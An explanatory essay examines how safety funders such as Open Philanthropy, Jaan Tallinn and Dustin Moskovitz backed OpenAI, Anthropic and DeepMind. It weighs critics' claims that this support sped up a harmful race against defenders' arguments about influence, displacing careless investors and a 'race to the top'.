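# Safety Funders, Frontier AI Labs and Near-Term Harm

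## Which labs safety funders have backed, and how

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three took money in their early years from safety funders, which are donors and foundations that give mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction.

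The biggest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Safety funders spend much of their AI budget on academics, think tanks and independent research groups. Some have also made grants to frontier labs, bought shares in them or taken seats on their boards. The labs that received this backing are OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

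More than a billion people now use AI products. Near-term harm is harm that AI systems already in use do to their users or to anyone else, such as when a chatbot encourages a teenager towards suicide or a swindler uses a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings. This harm can be severe, and it is called "near-term" to distinguish it from a possible future catastrophe, because it is already happening. A funder who backs a lab in the hope of preventing that catastrophe is also backing a company that sells AI products now.

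### What each kind of support gives a lab

How much a lab benefits from a funder's support depends heavily on the form it takes. A lab can spend an unrestricted grant on anything it does, including computing to train its next model or a safety researcher's salary. It can spend a ring-fenced grant only on a named purpose, such as safety research. That restriction is weaker if the lab would have paid for the research anyway, because the grant then frees the same amount of the lab's own money for other uses. Economists call this fungibility.

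People often use "investing in a lab" to describe acts that help the lab to different degrees. An investor who buys new shares from the company gives it cash, much as an unrestricted grant would, and gets part ownership in return. When an investor buys existing shares from an employee or an earlier backer, the money goes to the seller and the company receives nothing. The company may still gain a little indirectly, because staff are more willing to accept shares as pay when they know that somebody will buy them later. Holding shares bought years ago helps the lab even less, though the holder has a stake in the share price and, if the shares carry voting rights, a vote.

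A board seat gives its holder a vote on who runs the company and on its largest decisions, while a board observer attends meetings without voting. A seat is a funder's most direct form of influence over a lab's conduct, though grant conditions or private advice can also change what a lab does. The lab benefits too, because an outsider known for caution lends it some of that reputation just by sitting on the board.

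Public endorsement and career advice cost a funder next to nothing and may be worth a good deal to a lab, because skilled people who worry about AI risk are scarce and can choose where they work. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has long funded, has listed openings at frontier labs on its job board. Recruiters also go where such people gather. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for a San Francisco conference on effective altruism in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article on a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab put together. (Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to give and work where they can do the most measurable good.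 Many safety funders come out of it.)

Sometimes a safety funder's own staff go to work for a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a job he had held since 2019, researching the stakes of advanced AI, to help design Claude's character. The move involved no grant, but Anthropic gained a researcher whose work Open Philanthropy had funded for nearly seven years.

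### The money that went in

DeepMind was the first lab to receive such backing. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested in the London company soon after its founding in 2010. Since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for a reported £400 million, outside safety funders have been unable to buy its shares or vote as shareholders. Tallinn's stake matters mainly as the first case in which someone worried about AI invested in a company building it while the company was small enough for one investor to get a hearing, a pattern that later funders repeated.

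The largest grant went to OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in unrestricted support, paid at $10 million a year for three years. It took no equity. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit the office about once a week.

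OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support plus a seat on OpenAI's board. It chose unrestricted funding over the more obvious option, a grant restricted to safety research, because it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also endorsed OpenAI, describing the leadership as "highly value-aligned with us". The March 2017 grant therefore gave OpenAI a partnership and an endorsement as well as $30 million, and the money was the smaller part of that support.

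The write-up also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In late 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety research, and founded Anthropic. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

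Anthropic's first outside money came largely from the same circle. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. They bought new shares, so the money went to the company, which then had no product or revenue. Moskovitz and Tuna invested their own money rather than making a grant through Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

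A much larger investment came in 2022 from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then among the most prominent donors to work on AI risk. FTX paid Anthropic $500 million for non-voting shares. The exchange collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares to repay customers. Mathews and Goldman give the sale price as $884 million, but that covers only the first and larger block, sold in March 2024. A second sale a few months later brought the total to about $1.3 billion. Anthropic kept the original $500 million but received none of the sale proceeds, because the buyers were paying for existing shares.

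### The money now coming out

Safety funders no longer supply a noticeable share of what these companies spend. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The public offering alone raised about 650 times as much as the 2021 round. The shares and pledges from those early years have become some of the largest charitable fortunes, and money now flows mainly from the labs to charities, including those that work on AI safety.

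In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. The *Times* described the stake as worth billions of dollars at the flotation. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether Good Ventures holds the shares. If it does, a substantial part of the endowment behind the biggest safety funder now depends on the value of one frontier lab. *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, lists total assets of $7.94 billion and charitable spending of $377 million, but its latest tax return covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. Moskovitz has grown uneasy about Anthropic. He told the *Times*, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," and said that the company and its competitors should slow down.

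The founders' holdings are far bigger. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported from the company's filing that the seven own about 240 million shares each, worth about $20 billion apiece at the offer price of $83. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the combined pledge at $112 billion. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer had estimated the same pledges at $37.8 billion, already nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. The estimate tripled in nine months and could shrink as quickly. The money is also only pledged so far, and the founders have not committed it to AI safety in particular.

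Anthropic matched its early hires' donations three to one, and it says that roughly half its staff take part in donation matching, according to Olson (2026) in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Pollard notes that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of this money has yet to be donated. Some of it will probably pass through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which once helped to fund another frontier lab. When it changed its name, it also reorganised itself into funds for separate causes, including AI safety, that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna can join. It now invites approaches from anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year.

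The company has plans of its own. In October 2026 it announced an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it would commit 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the valuation of $1.5 trillion with which it came to market. Several conditions apply, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists them:

- Stockholders have to approve the 5%.
- For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares. It has no duty to.
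- The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns.
- It will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad.

The third condition matters most for who controls the money. American law requires private foundations to spend a minimum share of their endowments each year and to make their tax filings public, but it requires neither of limited liability companies. "Decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary," Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. It has also said that its safety research will stay inside the company, and its example of what the fund might pay for is help for workers displaced by AI. Under those plans, the fund would be a very large corporate charity, perhaps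 useful for some near-term harms, but not a safety funder in the sense used here.

Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching scheme together will dedicate about a fifth of its shares to public benefit. Going by the figures above, the founders own about 9% of the company, so 80% of their equity is roughly 7%, and the fund adds 5%. The remaining 7% or so would have to come from employees' donations and the company's matching gifts. If that is right, employees' giving, with the match, is about as large as the founders', and several thousand people will decide where it goes.

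OpenAI's arrangement differs because a charity controls the company. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a gift to the OpenAI nonprofit, and it received no shares in return. That nonprofit still exists, now as the OpenAI Foundation. As the company prepared to restructure, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and take a stake worth more than $100 billion. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a profit-making company with a social purpose in its charter.) The foundation ended up with 26%, valued at about $130 billion at the restructuring in late 2025, which AFP notes is more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. Olson reports that the foundation can appoint the company's board, which gives it more formal power over a frontier lab than any safety funder has ever had.

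The practical decision for safety funders has changed since 2017. Few can now finance a frontier lab, but many hold shares in one, expect donations from people who do, or advise young researchers on whether to work at one. Open Philanthropy anticipated part of this difficulty in a footnote to the 2017 write-up, where it explained that it avoided becoming any organisation's dominant funder because outsiders might then regard the funder as "more responsible for its actions than we want to be".

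How responsible a funder is depends on whether the favoured labs cause near-term harm, and whether the people who fund or profit from those labs share responsibility for it. It also depends on what a funder should do about any such harm, given that the same money and access might also lower the risk of something far worse.

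## The case for withholding support

Some critics believe safety funders have already done harm by backing frontier labs. They argue that the funders' money and goodwill helped build companies whose products now hurt people, and that the funders got little safety in return.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, made this case in *Wired* on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT. She had lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models, according to TIME. (She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) blamed effective altruism for "a race to proliferate harmful systems". She argued that money given in the name of safety had built the labs, and that their releases had set off the race.

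Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, had mixed reactions to Gebru. One agreed that AI systems already in use were hurting marginalised communities, but thought she was wrong to conclude that investors in AI companies had captured the safety research they paid for. This objection doesn't address her criticism of the labs. Another member admitted that hardly any prominent effective altruists had backed Gebru when she lost her job, and that people worried about near-term harm had some reason to feel ignored. *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors*, a post on the same forum, described researchers like her as natural allies.

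Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, reached a similar verdict in 2025 from a different starting point, the fear that AI will cause human extinction. He wrote for people who share that fear. He argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists", first by enlarging OpenAI's models and then by starting a company to compete with it. He also accused them of lobbying for weak rules, working with the American military and campaigning mostly on risks that cost the company little to address. Ellen acknowledged that he was presenting one side of the case.

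Put together, the critics' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Early support speeds a lab up.
2. A faster lab releases products sooner, which pushes its rivals to do the same.
3. Those products harm people.
4. A reputation for safety lowers the public and legal pressure on the lab.
5. So supporting the lab raises the total amount of harm.

### Whether support speeds a lab up

Ellen's best evidence is about OpenAI before 2021, when Anthropic's future founders worked there, and much of it comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with ten thousand advanced chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually. Amodei planned to get well ahead of other companies and then hold the models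 back while his team made them safe.

In January 2020, four future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas for how much a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Ellen thinks a team hoping to slow its rivals should never have published it.

All this is good evidence that safety-minded researchers sped up the technology, but much weaker evidence that funders did. Ellen says that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant kept OpenAI running after Elon Musk, its biggest backer, left, and that it made the company respectable among researchers who had doubted it. He offers no accounts or testimony for either claim. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the grant was decisive only if OpenAI would otherwise have run short of money or staff in the two years before that.

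When Tallinn replied that Anthropic's founders could have gone to venture capitalists, Ellen accepted that they could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. Ellen's argument therefore rests more on the endorsement that funding conveys than on the money itself. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for a similar reason, saying he did not want to signal approval of its plans.

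Career advice can also be a form of endorsement. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board advertised roles at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety, including IT support and prompt engineering, without warning applicants about either company. The charity removed one of the roles he had flagged and kept most of the others. In the discussion that followed, one person defended such jobs, arguing that worried employees can influence their colleagues, monitor the lab and blow the whistle if it turns reckless. Ellen replied that the labs were already reckless and that he had yet to see any whistleblowers. Neither of them could say how many engineers the labs had gained this way or how good they were, and the strength of the complaint depends on both.

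### The race between labs

The critics have firmer evidence that one lab's releases push others to hurry. In Hao's account, OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 in June 2020 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his staff to pool computing power and train one giant model, but executives held back until ChatGPT appeared, when they declared a "code red". Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT before spending heavily. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

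The same history makes it harder to blame the funders. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI had ended more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and the Amodeis had left the company by then. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for research until publicly available models had nearly caught up.

That restraint did not last. In 2023 Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July it released a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times ChatGPT's limit, and in October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that neither release was a major advance on the state of the art. Some early supporters, reportedly including Moskovitz, had understood that Anthropic would not push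 the frontier. According to a critic of the company, employees later said in conversation that this had been the strategy at the time, not a promise.

Gebru's example of the race was DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. She wrote that OpenAI had dropped a limit on realistic faces after a newer rival attacked such limits. OpenAI loosened the limit twice in 2022, and only the second change fits her account well. The first came in June, when it began letting testers share realistic faces of nonexistent people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reported that the company credited two new safeguards, including one that blocked images of public figures. Stability AI, the rival with the fewest restrictions, did not release Stable Diffusion to the public until 22 August (Willison, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, 2022).

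In September OpenAI went further and let users upload and edit photographs of real people. By then it had serious competition, and Verdict, a technology news site, linked the change to rivals that placed fewer restrictions on users. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022), OpenAI instead said it had better ways to detect misuse and that customers had asked for the feature, including a surgeon who wanted to show patients the likely results of an operation. Competition may well have hurried the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

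Events outside OpenAI may be more troubling. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at MIT, described Stable Diffusion in 2022 as an open-source copycat of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had designed to be safe. Stable Diffusion appeared little more than four months after DALL-E 2, and anyone could download and alter it. OpenAI had penalised users over about 450 of the first three million images made with DALL-E 2, but people were soon using Stable Diffusion to make fake nude pictures of celebrities. If Casper and colleagues are right, a careful lab can cause harm just by showing others, who may be careless, what is possible.

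Copying cannot explain the whole race, though. Google announced its own image generator in May 2022, only weeks after DALL-E 2, so it must have been working on one already.

### Whether a safety reputation shields a lab

Few people on either side deny that AI products harm some of their users, though they disagree about how many and how badly. The critics add that talk of safety makes the harm harder to stop. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, introduces a paper by her and the philosopher Émile Torres on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that people trying to build human-level AI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that found many AI ethicists were worried that talk of doomsday was helping technology companies and weakening efforts to regulate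 them.

That worry is about the whole industry. For it to bear on whether a funder should back one lab, the critics would need to show that the lab's own reputation wins it gentler treatment, and their evidence for this is mostly examples. A commenter on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, another forum post, said that many newcomers to AI safety think well of Anthropic by default because of its ties to effective altruism. That is believable, but it doesn't show that lawmakers treat Anthropic more gently.

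Ellen's main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic opposed creating a new agency to oversee these companies and letting the state sue them before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it. A safety-minded company did lobby for lighter rules, but to show that its reputation mattered, Ellen would have to show that legislators listened to Anthropic more than they would have listened to any other large employer. Amodei has said that the bill's supporters saw his eventual letter to the governor as a great help, so Anthropic's reputation may have lent weight to both its objections and its support. Because the bill dealt with catastrophes, its defeat is also little evidence about protection from near-term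 harm.

The critics have a better argument about the safety policies that labs write for themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become capable of causing catastrophes. Ahmed et al. (2026) object in *Whose Safety?* that under such policies, harm to Black and other marginalised people cannot trigger a company's duty to act. Anthropic's staff promoted the approach to the American and British governments, and in 2025 Amodei proposed a national transparency law along similar lines. If legislators adopt the labs' template, they may unintentionally leave out most near-term harm.

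Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was then one of the trustees with power to appoint Anthropic's directors, had answered part of this in 2023. He argued that voluntary policies make effective regulation more likely because they give outsiders a standard to hold companies to, but said they were no substitute for law. There is also little sign that talk of catastrophe has made the public complacent. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey of 2,407 Americans in which 59% supported calls to pause AI development.

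### Adding up the harm

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion still depends on the assumption that nothing the support pays for prevents as much harm as the support causes. Ellen thinks this is clearly true. He sees no safety research from Anthropic or its founders that could justify the speed-up.

An Anthropic employee who had joined the company in 2021 strongly disagreed, saying that many of Ellen's facts were wrong, that Hao was an unreliable source on Anthropic and that the company had published important safety research. The employee had also written down in advance what would justify resigning, including a severe or wilful breach of the scaling policy. But the employee did not list Ellen's errors, for lack of time, and relied partly on information outsiders cannot check. The reply is a reason to treat Ellen's account with some caution, especially where it depends on Hao, but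 does not refute it.

The harm a speed-up adds also depends on how protections develop. Suppose early support brings the whole spread of chatbots forward by a year. At any later date, people will have lived with them for one more year, and total harm to date will be higher by about a year's worth at the current level of use. With more than a billion users, that could be a great deal. But if companies make products safer mainly by learning from complaints and accidents, the improvements also arrive a year sooner, and the final total may hardly change. The extra year does lasting damage if protection depends on courts, schools and legislatures that won't act sooner just because chatbots arrive sooner. Gebru and Ellen both write as though protection depends on these institutions. They may be right, but neither argues for it.

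### Where critics would send the money

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models, organises protests and lobbies politicians. It and similar groups would rather funders paid for this kind of outside pressure than for access to the labs. Tallinn's published grant priorities included labels on AI products, speed limits on development and a global off-switch. Ellen thought that companies would find ways around most of these, and proposed to Tallinn that he fund local coalitions of residents, environmental groups and artists to fight new data centres.

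Blocking a data centre might slow the next model, but it would do little for someone an existing chatbot is harming. Laws that make companies pay for the damage their products cause would help that person more directly. Tallinn's list included such laws too, and Ellen liked them but thought lobbying had made them hard to pass. Some effective altruists raise a different objection to spending on near-term harm. They think such a grant has to do more good than the same money spent elsewhere, such as on malaria bed nets, and they have yet to see anyone make that case.

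The critics also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Ellen and PauseAI oppose the labs because they take the risk of extinction seriously, while Gebru and Torres regard the fear of extinction as part of the problem. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres treats people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to build it faster as sharing one worldview.

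Many ethicists also argue that work on unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already hurting, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the Distraction Argument. It counts against a grant to PauseAI almost as much as against one to OpenAI. *Mind the Gap!* treats the 2023 call for a pause as common ground between safety and ethics researchers, but *Measuring the Machine* reports that many ethics researchers were outraged by it.

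A funder who left the labs on the critics' advice would therefore still have to choose which critics to follow. The critics do agree on one practical demand. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build "well-defined and well-scoped systems". Ellen likewise wants companies to state what a product is for and test it for that use, as makers of medical devices must. A general-purpose chatbot from any company would not meet this demand.

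## The case for backing a lab despite near-term harm

Most of the safety funders who backed frontier labs feared what those labs were building. They backed the labs because they thought somebody would build the technology whatever funders did, and they could hope to change only who built it and how carefully. From that premise, a funder can make three independent arguments: that a position inside the lab lets it influence the lab's decisions, that its money keeps out a careless investor and the gains pay for safety work, and that one careful lab makes its rivals more careful.

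### A voice inside the lab

Open Philanthropy said it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI partly to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. It expected that such labs would probably be essential for technical safety research and for making worries about AI respectable, and that they would shape policy if transformative AI came near.

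Open Philanthropy said it made this grant far larger than its others in the field as a bet on AI arriving early. If transformative AI came within 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with much more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan more than ten years ahead, so being well placed to react seemed better than committing to one line of research. Its forecast of OpenAI's importance has held up very well.

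Karnofsky planned to use his seat on OpenAI's board to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's launch promise to spread AI as widely as possible, because it thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement between the two organisations, though it expected some to appear.

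Harm from products hardly enters this reasoning. Open Philanthropy expected further progress in AI to be "positive for society at large", with some risk from misuse and unintended consequences, and it thought that money for OpenAI would probably do good even without the partnership. On that view there was little near-term harm to outweigh. It planned an informal review each year, built around these questions:

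- Had the partnership changed what OpenAI did, or what Open Philanthropy thought?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading research groups?
- How closely did OpenAI's leaders agree with Open Philanthropy about the risks from advanced AI?

Renewal after three years would depend on whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing those risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. None of the questions concerns harm from products. That is understandable because OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell when it received the grant, but it began selling access to GPT-3 within months of the end of the three-year term. A funder who used the same questions today could renew a grant without considering how the lab's products affect users.

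A funder's influence outweighs near-term harm only if it changes a decision the lab would otherwise have got wrong, and the change prevents more harm than the funder's support adds. The decision could be about catastrophic risks or products. For example, a board member could insist that a company test a chatbot on conversations about self-harm before releasing it to teenagers.

But a funder loses influence as the lab grows. In April 2026, Tallinn said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that each stakeholder in Anthropic has "less and less voice". He added that events move so fast that anyone who lives elsewhere struggles to follow them. Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade the company to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Tallinn said he had not done so directly, and that he could not make any of these companies do something it didn't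 want to do. Moskovitz had a similar experience with OpenAI. He fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to the *New York Times* report that Jacobine excerpts.

Influence over a lab can also interfere with a funder's other work. Tallinn turned down a board seat at Anthropic because he thought it would conflict with his role at the Future of Life Institute, a group he co-founded that campaigns for limits on AI. He argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

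A defender of the 2017 grant could reply that influence matters most at the start, when a few dozen people are choosing a company's legal structure, directors and habits. A funder who waits until the lab is rich gets no say in those choices. Open Philanthropy also valued what it would learn from being close to OpenAI, which it could use even if it never changed a decision there. This reply is reasonable for catastrophic risk, since a choice about who can dismiss the chief executive may matter a decade later. It is weaker for near-term harm, because a lab makes decisions about age limits, advertising and launch dates once it has a product, and by then an early funder usually has less influence.

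### Displacing careless money and spending the gains

Tallinn, who by 2023 had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A company sells a limited number of shares in each funding round, so when a worried investor buys some, fewer are left for indifferent investors. This defence can work even if nobody at the lab listens to him.

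In 2025, he answered Ellen's criticisms online and summed up his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons: prominent AI founders raise money easily without him, he can give away more when he is richer, and his giving is more needed if AI advances quickly.

The last reason makes the investment a kind of hedge. Shares in AI companies should gain most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent. A philanthropist who had invested only in farmland might have comparatively little money then. None of this helps justify the 2017 grant to OpenAI, since a gift produces no proceeds.

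Some invented figures show what the argument needs. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a lab and other people would have supplied $9 million of it anyway. The lab is $1 million better off. If the stake grows to $1 billion and the investor gives all of it to safety work, safety receives $1,000 for every extra dollar that the lab received. More generally, let I be the sum invested, r the fraction that others would have supplied, and G the amount eventually given away. If each dollar given does s worth of good and each extra dollar for the lab does h worth of harm, the investment comes out ahead when:

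G × s > (1 − r) × I × h

Even a thousandfold ratio may not be enough to pass this test, because h could be enormous. If early money decides whether a company survives its first year, those few dollars are partly responsible for everything the company later does. The value of s could also be negative. Tallinn said on an earlier episode of Manifold, in 2024, that companies immediately use nearly every advance in safety research to make their models more capable.

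Tallinn admits he is unsure of the sign of his effect, meaning whether it is good or bad overall. When Ellen asked whether the safety work he funded had made up for the development and competition his investments encouraged, he agreed that it was a real question. He said the same uncertainty kept coming up in debates over his grants. In 2026 he told Manifold that "sign uncertainties are everywhere".

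He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", because another lab would add to the competition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Neither Anthropic, which said it never signs petitions, nor the other labs he had funded signed it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He complained that people who were worried in private avoided doing anything about it in public. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such work. Even so, he said in 2025 that a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better.

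His practice is also a little at odds with the claim that founders don't need him. In 2024 he said that he always stays a small investor to avoid speeding companies up, but he wouldn't need this rule if other investors would replace every dollar he held back. He had also led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which is hard to call a small role.

Critics can also point out that many people reason as Tallinn does. Tallinn says that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute follow similar policies. Any one of them may be replaceable, but the lab might have struggled if all the worried investors had stayed away together. Ellen argued that they should have done so in 2021. Tallinn conceded that it was fair to judge his choice as a policy for everyone in his position. But he denied that a boycott would have stopped Anthropic, saying it could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better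 terms. As he understood it, the founders took his money because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to determine their early strategy.

If he is right, a boycott would have left Anthropic with the same money and greedier owners, as the displacement argument predicts. He acknowledged that having investors known to care about safety might have helped the company recruit. An ordinary venture capitalist could not have provided that benefit, so this part of his support may have been irreplaceable.

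Timing is another weakness. Tallinn could not easily sell his shares while Anthropic was private, and he acknowledged that his policy works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon. The flotation should ease that. But the harm to users still comes first, and the donations come years later, mostly for a different problem. Someone who has lost savings to a voice-cloning scam gains nothing from a grant for alignment research. An investor could set aside part of the gains for people whom AI is hurting now. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing one such harm, AI's effect on jobs, and has suggested that its new fund might pay particular groups of people directly.

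### A careful lab among careless ones

A funder with no say in a company's decisions and no investment gains to donate might still do good by helping a careful company reach the frontier of AI development. Anthropic calls this idea a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards instead of cutting them. Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* gives the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and describes a steady stream of published research that others could use.

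Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test so far of whether one lab's safety practices can spread. In a review of the policy after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also reported that some companies had built filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

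Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy also changed behaviour inside Anthropic. He believes that without something like it, the company would not have made its models so hard to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) on chemical and biological weapons. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a written company goal got them to co-operate. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

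Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could have pushed every lab to adopt a safety framework. The British government asked leading AI companies for their safety policies in autumn 2023, before its summit at Bletchley Park. Anthropic's policy probably gave the others a model to copy, but they might well have written something similar without it.

Carlsmith argues more broadly, in his essay on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, that a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't do, or can't do as well. It can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, demonstrate frightening behaviour before it causes damage, and lobby for good regulation with unusual credibility. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and he tentatively thinks they outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry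 when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise have been doing something else.

He is about to start work at Anthropic despite severe reservations. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic itself could be the cause. He thinks the only acceptable reason to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is that somebody else would otherwise do it, and that a wiser world would not let any company try. He is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he is especially wary of relying on it to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business.

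Anthropic gave critics a reason to share that worry in February 2026, when it dropped what many people had understood as a commitment to stop on its own if its safeguards were not ready. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place.

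*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, complains, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees insisting, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy was a binding commitment. GovAI, a research institute, raises the possibility in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Rivals copied the earlier policy, so they could also copy the retreat from it, which would reverse the race to the top.

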